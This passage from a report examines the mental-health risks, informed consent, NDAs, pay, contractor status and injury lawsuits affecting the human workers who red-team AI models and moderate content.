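None of these studies estimates how many red teamers have PTSD, depression or any other disorder. Zhang and colleagues' survey could not have done so even with the right questions, because it included only nine red teamers. Even if none of them had been ill, the true rate of illness could still have been as high as about a third. Applying the rates found in moderators to red teamers would be guesswork.

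A useful study would list everyone who starts red teaming at several developers and vendors over a year, including contractors and crowdworkers, then invite people from the list and record how many decline. Participants would complete questionnaires before their first session, after three, six and twelve months, and after leaving the job. The questionnaires would cover depression, anxiety, trauma symptoms and sleep, with separate questions about guilt and shame. Clinicians would then interview everyone who scored above a clinical cut-off and a random sample of the others.

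The researchers would also need records of what each person had seen. Red-teaming software can log the prompts, the AI system's responses and the time spent on them, which is more reliable than asking people how often they were upset. Participants would need a written exemption from their NDAs, and their employers should not be able to see what individuals told the researchers.

The study would have to be large. If about 10% of red teamers had a disorder, measuring that rate to within three percentage points would take at least 385 people at the final assessment. If participants dropped out at the same rate as in the TaskUs study of moderators, researchers would have to recruit more than 900 red teamers. Even Meta's red team for Llama 2 was much smaller than that, so several companies would probably have to take part.

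The results would still need a comparison group, because some people would have become depressed in any job. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing people who provoke harmful output with people who only view AI-generated material. New workers who label such material at the same vendor would be a good choice because their pay, managers and contracts would be similar.

A smaller experiment could test more directly whether provoking the material causes harm beyond that of reading it. Researchers would pair up volunteers and randomly choose one of each pair to write the prompts. The other would read the same output in the same order. If the writers felt more guilt or had more intrusive memories over the following week, the difference could not be due to the material itself. For ethical reasons the output would have to be fairly mild, so a finding of no difference would not rule out harm from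 months of worse material.

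## What informed consent requires, and where it fails

Nobody can yet tell new red teamers how likely the work is to make them ill, so they consent to a risk of unknown size. Some developers still treat consent as a main safeguard. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, write that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can lead to "decreased productivity or psychological harm". They call informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources "crucial" for reducing these risks.

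The paper does not explain how OpenAI obtains consent. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer's instructions to red teamers might contain, such as the model's known abilities, its existing safeguards, the priority subjects and the format for reporting results. The list does not include a warning about the material. OpenAI may well use an unpublished consent form, but outsiders cannot judge it.

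The usual definition of informed consent comes from research on human participants. In the Belmont Report of 1979, a US government commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must also tell participants that they can withdraw at any time, but withdrawal is harder to arrange in paid work. Red teaming is usually a job, and people normally take a job by accepting a contract, so employers can choose whether to meet the Belmont standard unless a law or an ethics board requires it.

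### Disclosure

Under the Belmont standard, people should be told whatever a reasonable volunteer would want to know before deciding. For a red teamer, that includes the topics, the medium, the hours per day, and whether the job involves studying real material. It also includes what is known about the risk and the fact that most of the figures come from content moderators.

Recruiters usually disclose less. Handshake's advertisement covers so many subjects that applicants cannot tell which ones they will work on. The recruiter may not know either, and the developer may want to keep an unreleased product secret. Developers could solve much of this problem by having applicants sign an NDA and then describing the project to them before they accept the work.

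The version of the model also matters to consent. Ahmad and colleagues compare testing a model before and after it has safeguards, but only in terms of what the developer learns. A model without safeguards refuses less often, so its testers probably see more harmful output per hour. Someone who agreed to test a finished product has not agreed to that additional exposure.

Even a careful employer cannot describe all the output in advance, because developers hire red teamers partly to find what nobody expected. When red teamers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its answers, which a list of forbidden subjects would not have prepared anyone for.

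US research rules require researchers running medical trials, where appropriate, to warn participants that a treatment may have unforeseeable risks and to promise to share important new findings that could change their minds about taking part. The leader of a red team could do the same by describing the worst output so far whenever a new version of the model arrives.

### Understanding

A consent form that testers sign on their first morning, along with tax and payroll papers, shows very little about what they have understood. Doctors sometimes ask patients to explain a procedure in their own words. A red-team employer could likewise ask new testers what they expect to see and how they would stop the work if they wanted to.

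People can understand every sentence on a consent form and still not know how the work will affect them. In *Affective Forecasting* (2003), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert reviewed evidence that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long future events will upset them. If that applied to red-teaming, most applicants would expect to feel worse than they eventually do. Research by the economist George Loewenstein suggests the opposite, since he found that calm people underestimate how much a strong emotion will affect them later.

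Neither body of research covers weeks of exposure to disturbing material, and nobody seems to have compared red teamers' expectations with their later reactions. An average reaction would also be of limited use, because consent matters most for the minority who become ill. Some effects develop slowly. The crime analysts who came to see danger everywhere had read hundreds of reports, and might not have predicted the change or noticed it.

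Talking to someone who has done the work may help applicants decide whether to take it. Pendse and colleagues describe advice to conflict photographers to ask colleagues what handling similar material is like, though that advice is meant to prepare people for the work. A paid trial session would let applicants see some of their own reactions, but mild examples reveal little about how people would react to the worst material, and severe ones could cause the harm that the trial is supposed to help them avoid.

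### Freedom to refuse

The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion, which involves a threat, from undue influence, which can come from an excessive reward or from pressure by someone in authority. A manager who asks a junior employee to help test how a model responds to prompts about self-harm may pressure her without making a threat.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers it unlikely that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their personal data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. This concern applies at least as strongly when an employer asks red-teamers to look at images of mutilated bodies. An employer that relies on consent should therefore be able to show that people can refuse without losing anything.

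Contractors may have even less freedom to refuse. The African content moderators whose work permits had expired could hardly have turned down a task, and red teamers who depend on one vendor for their income could face similar pressure. A poor person with few options may still be able to consent, since she may understand the work well and have good reasons to take it. A ban on hiring her would leave her worse off.

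This is a good reason not to exclude people from the work, but it doesn't justify giving them no choice within it. The vendor could usually let her skip a subject and keep her job, at little cost. The vendor is responsible for any penalty for skipping the subject, even though it didn't cause her poverty. High pay may also distort consent, depending on the amount, but low pay is the more common complaint in this kind of work.

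Invited experts have other reasons not to refuse. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies sometimes reward them with prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model gives red teamers an unfair advantage over other researchers and businesses. Early access also puts pressure on the red teamers, since an academic who needs it for her research has a reason not to complain.

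A company can check whether people feel able to refuse by counting how often they refuse. If 30 people test AI systems for sexually violent content over six months and nobody declines, the material may be fairly mild, or people may not believe they have a choice. An anonymous survey could help tell these apart.

### Withdrawal

Withdrawing from paid work usually costs money. People paid by the set, like Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers, have a reason to finish a set even if they want to stop. A contractor who leaves a project early may lose the rest of the fee and perhaps an invitation to the next project. An employee may have to resign unless the company has other work to offer.

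Study participants can often ask researchers to delete their data, but a red teamer's data may be impossible to delete completely. When OpenAI built automated tests for DALL-E 3, an image generator, it used GPT-4 to produce more prompts from those the red teamers had written, according to Ahmad and colleagues. If a red teamer based a prompt on an assault she suffered and later wanted it removed, the developer could delete the original but might not be able to trace every variant. Before testers write anything personal, they should know how long they have to withdraw it.

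Withdrawing prevents further exposure but cannot undo what red-teamers have already seen. It therefore protects them best if they can do it early, before they feel ill enough to justify it.

### What non-disclosure agreements can forbid

The need to protect unrepaired flaws justifies keeping secret how an attack works, and perhaps information about the unreleased product, but it doesn't justify stopping testers from saying that they have nightmares.

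Pendse and colleagues suggest that emotional experiences may fall outside red teamers' NDAs, but that would help only those who know it. A contractor who is unsure, cannot afford a lawyer, and could lose her income over a breach will probably say nothing. NDAs can also undermine consent before the work begins, because former red teamers may be afraid to tell applicants what the job was like.

The law limits what an NDA can forbid, but these limits do not protect every red teamer. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss pay and working conditions with each other or with a union, and an NDA cannot take this right away. The Act does not cover independent contractors, and many red teamers are contractors. In the UK, a contract cannot prevent workers from making a "protected disclosure", such as reporting a danger to health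 to the safety regulator.

Neither protection clearly covers a red teamer who tells her husband why she cannot sleep. A therapist's duty of confidentiality makes a leak unlikely, but a red teamer who confides in one may still have broken her contract. An employer can remove the doubt by writing exceptions into the NDA. The table lists one possible set, which goes further than the law requires in either country.

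| Listener | What the red teamer may talk about | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | The kind of work, its subjects and how it has affected her | The product and the prompts |
| Doctor or therapist | Also what she saw, in as much detail as treatment needs | The exact wording of an attack |
| Colleagues and union | Pay, hours, workload, subjects, support and injuries | Unrepaired flaws, if the listener is outside the project |
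| Lawyer or public authority | Anything relevant to a claim or complaint | Only what is irrelevant to it |

Exceptions like these would also make it easier for red teamers from different companies to talk to each other about how the work felt, as Pendse and colleagues recommend. They suggest a professional organisation modelled on the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA could arrange this.

### Asking people to use their own experience

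Ahmad and colleagues call the risk of harm "especially concerning" for red teamers from marginalised groups. They also advise developers to consider gender, age, location and language when choosing red teamers, so developers may deliberately recruit people they believe are at higher risk. The paper proposes no extra protection for these recruits.

Agreeing to test a model for hate speech is different from agreeing to draw on one's own experiences of it. A Muslim red teamer may be willing to read abuse of Muslims without wanting to write down what strangers have shouted at her in the street. Her employer should ask separately whether she is willing to use such experiences, and should not single her out because of her name or appearance.

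A Muslim red-teamer who is asked to test a model for insults to Muslims may find it hard to refuse, even if her manager is considerate. She knows that if she declines, the model may go on to insult other Muslims in ways that her colleagues failed to notice. This pressure comes from her loyalty to them, so a promise that refusing will not affect her job does not remove it.

Keeping her away from the subject for her own good would also be wrong, because it would deprive her of paid work and of influence over a product that affects her. It would be better to ask every red teamer privately whether there are subjects on which they would like to use their own experience. The answers could reveal someone's religion, sexuality or history of abuse, so they should go to a person outside the project's management.

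People from a targeted group could help define the harm, list coded insults or correct the scoring guide without further exposure to harmful outputs, while others carry out the attacks and read the results. The developer would lose some of the improvisation that makes personal experience valuable in an attack, but might gain advice from people who would never agree to carry one out.

### Testing for child sexual abuse material

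When red teamers test AI systems for CSAM, neither their consent nor their employer's permission makes an illegal image legal. The UK's criminal ban on CSAM also covers AI-generated images, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms.

Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the government to make regulations that give a legal defence to people it authorises to test whether technology can produce prohibited material. According to a government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Nobody can use this defence until ministers make the regulations, which they do not appear to have done yet.

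Besides images of children, the planned defence covers other offences, including those involving extreme pornography, fake intimate images of adults and the possession of written guides to abusing children. Red teamers who work only with text may need it too, because a chatbot could write such a guide and leave the tester with a document that is a crime to possess without a legitimate reason.

The act also creates an offence of making or adapting an image generator for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Even so, a red teamer who retrains a model to see whether its safeguards can be removed would be wise to get authorisation first.

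Ministers will be able to attach conditions to an authorisation and make breaching them a crime punishable by a fine. Section 111 does not mention the testers' welfare, but PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government plans a group of experts to oversee the testing and support researchers who may be emotionally affected by it. Ministers could go further by making every authorisation conditional on psychological support for testers and a right to refuse the work. Contractors would also need to know, before agreeing to the work, whether the company's authorisation covers them personally.

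In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) found no federal protection in the United States for companies or researchers who test for CSAM. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own CSAM laws, but these exemptions do not protect testers from federal prosecution.

It can also be hard to tell in advance whether an image would be illegal. A federal statute covers obscene computer-generated images even if no real child exists (Traverse Legal, *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*). But the constitutional right to free speech protects some AI-generated material, though not faked pornographic images of real teenage girls, according to Pfefferkorn (2024, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*). A red teamer does not know which kind of image the model will produce until it appears.

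Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to create a narrow exemption for testing. Critics fear that offenders would pose as testers to exploit it. She suggests limiting it to a particular company's employees and contractors, which would partly address this concern but could exclude independent researchers. The Department of Justice could instead announce that it will not prosecute testers, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, but a later administration could reverse that.

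In July 2026 the advice to companies was still to stay within existing law. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Technology Coalition, an industry group, recommends that companies test with lawful material and prepare for illegal output that appears anyway. The group has also written a template for reporting such output to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports. The template identifies the material as test output so that the police do not look for a suspect.

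Red teamers who might come across illegal output therefore need to be told, before they start, to stop if they see it and not to copy or share the image. They also need to know whom to call and whether their name will appear in a report. The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a way to test a model's capabilities without generating any output. If the method proves reliable, it would remove both the legal risk and the exposure, and could make many of these instructions unnecessary.

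### A consent procedure for a two-week project

Suppose a vendor hires 12 contractors to test a chatbot that produces text and images. They will work six hours a day for ten days, at $30 an hour. The vendor divides the work into categories, and contractors choose the ones they are willing to do.

| Category | What testers may see | Setting at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and hacking | Technical text and fake messages | On |
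| Hate speech | Insults, propaganda and caricatures | Off; personal experience is a separate choice |
| Violence | Descriptions and pictures of injury and torture | Off; text and images are separate choices |
| Self-harm | Text that encourages or explains it | Off |
| Child safety | Text conversations that test whether the chatbot recognises grooming | Off; no attempts to obtain illegal material |

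A few days before the project, applicants receive a written description and talk to an experienced red teamer who has no part in hiring. They sign an NDA with the exceptions described earlier, learn what the product is, and have two days to decide. The description could begin like this:

> You will try to make a chatbot produce harmful text and images, and you will look at the results. Some people who do similar work have had nightmares, unwanted memories and lasting distress. Nobody knows how common this is among red teamers. You can switch off any topic at any time without giving a reason. If you leave early, we will pay you for the hours you were due to work.

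The first morning is a paid trial with mild examples. Contractors then explain in their own words what the work involves and select the categories they are willing to work on in the testing software, which assigns them only those. The team leader sees how many people are available for each category but not their names. In a group of 12 she may be able to guess who refused a category, so the vendor also promises in the contract not to use refusals in later hiring decisions.

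The software asks for consent again on the third and sixth days, whenever the developer supplies a new version of the model, and whenever the output is worse than described. If someone does not answer, the software switches the category off.

People soon learn to click through such questions without thinking, so on the sixth day each contractor also talks briefly with someone outside the project's management. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring red teamers' wellbeing can turn into surveillance, and that bad results may increase the employer's legal liability. An employer may therefore prefer not to ask. To keep the conversation useful and private, the vendor records only changes to the person's categories.

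Contractors who want to stop can change category, move to a task such as editing reports at the same pay, or leave and receive the rest of their wages. These payouts can be a small share of the project's total wages, which are $21,600. If two people leave after the fourth day with 36 hours remaining each, the vendor pays them $2,160 between them, or 10% of the total. To deter people from signing up just to collect the money, the vendor might pay only three days' wages to anyone who leaves in the first two days.

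If only one contractor chooses child safety, the vendor cannot make up the shortage by pressing the others to change their minds. It can recruit more people, automate some of the tests, or tell the developer that the category has not had enough testing. Nobody seems to have tried this exact procedure with red teamers, so its effect on their health is unknown. It is meant only to ensure that people who see the material have agreed to see it.

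### Whether consent relieves an employer of its duty of care

Adults are free to take dangerous jobs. If a company has been honest about the risk and a red teamer insists on continuing, it may seem unfair to blame the company when she becomes ill. The English Court of Appeal accepted a limited version of this argument in *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), a case about stress at work. An employer does not breach its duty by letting a willing employee continue if the only effective way to protect her would be to dismiss or demote her.

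Employers can usually reduce the risk to red teamers, for example by changing the subject they work on or shortening their sessions. A red teamer who accepts that a violent image may stay with her is accepting the risk that remains after her employer has taken sensible precautions. Her consent does not excuse the employer from taking them, and she has not agreed to look at such images for eight hours without a break.

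British law has long treated physical danger in this way. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man kept working although he knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head, and one fell on him. The House of Lords held that staying did not mean he had accepted the risk of his employer's negligence. A 1977 law also prevents UK businesses from using contracts to escape liability for injuries they cause through negligence, including mental harm. The general duty in US federal safety law is narrower, since it protects employees from death and serious physical harm.

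Pendse and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that the employer should be held responsible, comparing psychological support to firefighters' protective clothing. Employers have to provide that clothing even though firefighters know that fires are dangerous. The comparison assumes that psychological support protects the mind about as well as the clothing protects the body, which is less certain. But it correctly identifies the employer as the one able to act. The employer sets the workload and can see whether earlier testers became ill, while a new red teamer knows only what the employer tells her.

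A signed warning may strengthen a worker's legal case against the company. In January 2020, Casey Newton reported in *The Verge* that Accenture, a vendor, had asked YouTube moderators in Texas to sign a statement acknowledging that the work could lead to PTSD. The statement may have helped some of them decide whether to stay. It also showed that Accenture knew about the danger, which would make it harder for the company to argue that it could not have foreseen an injury.

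## Pay, contracts and compensation for injury

A red teamer who becomes ill from the work needs treatment and an income. Her contract largely determines whether she gets them, because in many countries only employees are entitled to sick pay and injury insurance. Pay also affects who takes the work, which subjects they accept and how long they stay.

### What different testers earn

Nobody appears to have surveyed red teamers about their pay, so the figures below come from different sources, and some are for related occupations. The figure for staff is from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the figure for invited experts is from a *Financial Times* report on the people who tested GPT-4. For vendors, New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) gives the rates that Scale AI's Outlier platform allegedly advertised, and Communications Workers of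 America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the results of a US survey. The bounty figure is from OpenAI's own announcement.

| Kind of worker | Pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried staff | Median of $124,910 a year, or about $60 an hour | US information security analysts, May 2024 |
| Invited experts | About $100 an hour | GPT-4 red teamers, reported in April 2023 |
| Vendor contractors | $25 to $40 an hour, as advertised | AI training tasks on Outlier, from a suit filed in December 2024 |
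| Data workers | Median of $15 an hour | 160 people in the US, published in 2025 |
| Bounty hunters | $25,000 for the first complete success | OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5, 2025 |
| Volunteers | Nothing | Public events |

Workers can receive much less than the advertised rate. The suit against Scale AI alleges that an algorithm reduced or denied payments. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes pay cuts for overtime. Unpaid time lowers the effective hourly rate too. If a contractor were unpaid for 34% of her working time, an advertised $25 to $40 an hour would come to $16.50 to $26.40. The lower figure is slightly below California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90.

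Pay seems to depend more on scarce expertise than on exposure to disturbing material. OpenAI offered a bounty for getting GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, which mostly involves reading technical prose. Contractors who test for abuse and gore probably see more disturbing material for less money, because vendors can replace them more easily.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

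The best-known dispute over pay in AI safety work was about data labelling, not red teaming. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in *TIME* in January 2023, revealed that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of abusive text to Sama, a vendor with workers in Nairobi. OpenAI needed labelled examples to build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers read and categorised passages about child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture.

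The lowest-paid workers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire. Business Today reports that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of their work, under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama told *TIME* that this fee also covered costs such as premises and managers. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for wages and mental health support, and that workers could refuse assignments without penalty.

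A developer can pay a vendor a reasonable fee while the vendor's red teamers earn very little. To ensure they earn a decent wage, the developer would have to write that wage into the contract and check that the workers receive it.

### Whether disturbing work should pay more

*TIME* reported that Sama paid its junior labellers a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. The bonus was hazard pay, which is extra money for dangerous or unpleasant work. Supporters of hazard pay think people who accept a risk for someone else's benefit deserve something in return. Hazard pay also gives employers a financial reason to make the work safer, if they can stop paying it once the danger has gone.

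One objection to hazard pay is that it can lead people to accept harm they would otherwise refuse. Sama's bonus made up 29% of a junior labeller's combined salary and bonus, and someone living on so little could hardly afford to give it up. Ethicists call an offer an undue inducement when it is so attractive that people misjudge the risk and agree to something against their own interests.

Studies of medical research give this worry limited support. In 2004, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked 126 patients with high blood pressure about imaginary drug trials that differed in risk and payment. More money made the patients more willing to take part, but not noticeably less sensitive to risk. Cynthia Cryder and colleagues found in 2010 that people took a high payment as a warning and spent longer reading about the risks.

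Considering an imaginary trial for a few minutes is quite different from doing months of paid work, though. A red teamer may judge the risk correctly when she starts and still continue after she begins having nightmares, because she has come to depend on the extra money.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2004 that worries about undue inducement are really worries about excessive risk, and that the remedy is to stop the dangerous study. By the same reasoning, if a red-teaming job that involves six hours of violent video a day is too dangerous to offer at $60 an hour, lowering the pay to $15 would not make it acceptable.

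Low pay is the greater wrong on this view, because it leaves people with the same exposure and less money. It can still tempt people into the work, as the Kenyan labellers took it for under $2 an hour. Low pay also makes tasks harder to refuse. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 86% of the data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. People in that position may accept almost any task, even without a bonus.

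This is a good argument for paying red teamers more, but it doesn't settle whether the extra money should depend on the subject. In the two-week project described earlier, contractors worked 60 hours at $30 an hour whatever they tested. If the vendor had instead paid $20 an hour, plus another $10 an hour for violent material, anyone who refused that material would have lost $600, a third of the full fee. The flat rate avoids this penalty, but it pays nothing extra to people who take on the worst subject.

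The vendor could offer testers a shorter day instead of a cash bonus, paying for six hours and asking for four. This would still be an inducement, but accepting it would reduce a tester's exposure. The vendor would need 50% more people to get the same number of testing hours, which is probably why a cash bonus is the more obvious choice.

### Paying by the success or by the item

Paying for each successful attack ties a red teamer's income to the harmful material she sees. If a vendor pays $5 for each harmful answer, she has to obtain four an hour to earn $20, however safe the model becomes. That takes about 11 attempts if 35% succeed, and 40 if the developer improves the safeguards and only 10% succeed.

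If she were paid by the hour, the same improvement would reduce her exposure to harmful answers without changing her income. If she kept making 11 attempts an hour, she would see about one harmful answer instead of four.

Paying testers for each success encourages them to repeat a trick that works and to concentrate on the subjects where the model is weakest, whether or not they can tolerate those subjects. If the vendor pays more for severe output, testers have a reason to push for something worse after they have shown that the safeguard fails. In a bounty program, a tester who obtains the same terrible image a day after a rival may earn nothing for it.

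Payment per attempt or per conversation rewards speed, whether or not the output is harmful, and makes breaks expensive. Anthropic's Mechanical Turk workers had this problem because they earned a fixed amount for each set of conversations. A 2010 literature review by Johansson, Rask and Stenberg found negative effects of piece rates on health and safety in 27 of 31 relevant studies. Much of that literature concerned physical injury, and nobody seems to have compared payment methods among red teamers. But the effect on breaks should be similar, because red teamers, like forestry workers, lose money when they take unpaid rest.

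### What contractors lose

Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists protections that California employees have and independent contractors lack, including a minimum wage, overtime pay, and meal and rest breaks. It includes trying to elicit harmful responses among the tasks these contractors do. The firm represents workers who are suing AI vendors, so it has an interest in the subject, but its list of protections is a fair summary of the law.

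Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, but a red teamer who works as a contractor usually has to find her own and may have to pay for therapy herself. She normally has no paid sick leave, so if she stops working for a month because she cannot sleep, she loses a month's income.

Workers' compensation does not cover red-teamers who work as contractors. This insurance pays for treatment and part of the lost wages when employees are hurt by their work. Employees do not have to prove that the employer did anything wrong, but in return they usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. Contractors can sue, but they have to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused their illness, which can take years.

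Even red teamers who are employees would not always be compensated for psychiatric injury. In California, a worker who claims for one needs a recognised diagnosis and must show that events at work were more than half the cause. She must usually have worked for the employer for at least six months, unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused the injury. A red teamer employed for a three-month project who became mentally ill would therefore probably get nothing. Several other US states do not compensate most workers for mental illness without a physical injury.

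For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Only 23% of respondents had health insurance from their employer. Respondents had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year with no unpaid weeks off.

Two-thirds (66%) also spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% of respondents said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours would earn about $11.76 per hour at the computer.

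The survey is weaker evidence about red teamers because it covers data work in general, and a union that wants to organise these workers may have reached the dissatisfied ones more easily. It still shows that poor conditions are not confined to outsourced work in countries such as Kenya.

### The dispute over who is a contractor

A company cannot turn an employee into a contractor just by calling them one in the agreement. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work.

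A vendor that exists to supply red teamers would have trouble meeting the second requirement, because red teaming is its usual business. A security consultant who has many clients and tests one chatbot for a bank might meet all three. Monitoring can also be evidence of control. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about tracking and identity checks on Outlier. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and the complaints concern privacy, not employment.

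Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI over unpaid wages in December 2024. He alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated. Scale AI disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether the workers were employees under the California rule.

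Clarkson filed a similar suit against another vendor, Surge AI, in May 2025. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI that month, Gazetteer SF reported. According to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. The contractors Cox interviewed mostly reviewed ordinary chatbot material and other contractors' work, and were not red teamers.

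### Injury claims by content moderators

Almost all the known injury cases come from content moderation. They differ in what the workers had to prove, as the table shows.

| Case | Work | What the workers had to prove | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scola v Facebook*, US | Moderation | That Facebook negligently failed to protect them | $52 million settlement, 2020 |
| Moderator in Barcelona, Spain | Moderation | That work was the sole cause of the illness | Win for the moderator, 2024 |
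| Moderators against Meta and Sama, Kenya | Moderation | Violations of labour and other rights | Reported win for 187 moderators, April 2026 |
| *Young v ByteDance*, US | Moderation | Negligence by TikTok's owner | One of two plaintiffs could proceed, 2023 |
| *Schuster v Scale AI*, US | Disturbing prompts and conversations with AI | Negligence and unfair business practices | No known ruling on the injuries |

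Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook content through a vendor, sued Facebook in 2018 after developing PTSD. The settlement covered about 11,250 moderators in four states. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and those diagnosed with PTSD or a related condition could claim up to $50,000. The average was about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the job had caused anyone's illness, so other workers cannot cite the settlement as proof that it did.

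In January 2024, newspapers reported a ruling in a Barcelona case in which the court found that a content moderator's work was the only trigger of his psychiatric illness and treated the illness as a work accident. He worked for a subsidiary of the vendor Telus that reviewed material for Facebook and Instagram. He did not have to prove that his employer had been careless. Spanish sick pay is higher and starts sooner after a work accident than during an ordinary illness.

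Requiring work to be the sole cause of an illness would exclude many people from compensation. A red teamer who had been depressed before, or who drew on her own experience of abuse to write prompts, might struggle to show that the work alone had made her ill.

Content moderators in Kenya first had to establish that they could sue Meta. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook for Sama, sued both companies in 2022. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered in the country. The employment court rejected that argument in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in September 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

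A second group of about 185 moderators sued over mass redundancies. Some said they had watched horrific material for eight hours a day for about $414 a month, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. In June 2023, a judge ordered the companies to keep the moderators' jobs open and pay them until the full hearing. The order was only interim, though Foxglove (2023), a British organisation that supports the moderators, called it "a massive victory". Settlement talks collapsed that October.

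The group then filed medical evidence with a claim for 25.9 billion shillings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. That is roughly $200 million, or more than $1 million per person. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the group. In the small US study that used clinical interviews, one moderator in 19 had PTSD. The Kenyan moderators were seeking damages and had volunteered for assessment, so their rate can't be applied to moderators in general.

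The court postponed its rulings on 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). On 27 April, allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 moderators over alleged labour rights violations, according to a summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The ruling does not necessarily mean the court found that moderation made them ill, because the claims also concerned dismissal, union activity and privacy.

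Two US moderators, Ashley Velez and Reece Young, sued TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, instead of the vendors they had worked for. The judge first rejected both moderators' claims under California's unfair competition law because they had worked outside the state. He later dismissed Velez's remaining claims, Courthouse News reported, because her contract with her vendor, Telus, required private arbitration instead of going to court, and she could not avoid that by suing only TikTok. He let Young's remaining claims go ahead. A red teamer could face both obstacles if she tests a Californian company's model from another state under a vendor's contract that requires arbitration.

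Later suits include one by Neal Barber, who moderated the pornography site Chaturbate. He alleges that he suffered psychological trauma because his employers did not provide standard protections, according to Court Watch.

### The suit over disturbing prompts

The case closest to red teaming is *Schuster v Scale AI*. On 17 January 2025, contractors filed a class action in a federal court in California against Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem. They allege that the firms misdescribed the work, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit*).

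The contractors say they had to enter material about suicide, child sexual assault and violence into AI models and monitor the results. Some describe hours-long conversations in which the AI kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. This work is closer to interactional labour than content moderation is, because the workers helped to create the material. Some of it may not have been red teaming, but training meant to teach the model good answers rather than expose bad ones.

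According to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, the contractors claim to have suffered PTSD, depression, anxiety, moral injury and "institutional betrayal" (an employer's failure to prevent or respond properly to distressing events). To win on negligence, they must show that the firms breached a duty of care owed to them and that the breach caused their injuries. Even if their guilt about what they wrote is real, it might be hard to win damages for it, because moral injury, unlike depression, is not a formal diagnosis.

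Causation may be the hardest part of a compensation claim to prove. A contractor who became depressed while writing about suicide may also have had unstable pay and no health insurance. Firms can argue that her illness had other causes, and there is too little research on red teamers to estimate how likely she would have been to become ill without the work.

A finding that Scale AI wrongly treated the plaintiffs as contractors could help them if the company bought no workers' compensation insurance for them. Employees normally have to use workers' compensation instead of suing for negligence, but California lets them sue an employer that failed to buy the insurance, and presumes that the employer was negligent unless it proves otherwise.

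The $12.5 million settlement in McKinney's case resolved wage claims and does not establish that anyone was injured. The *Schuster* contractors may settle without a ruling, as Facebook's moderators did. A settlement would get the contractors money sooner, but other red teamers would still not know what a developer or vendor owes them.

### The 2026 treaty on platform work

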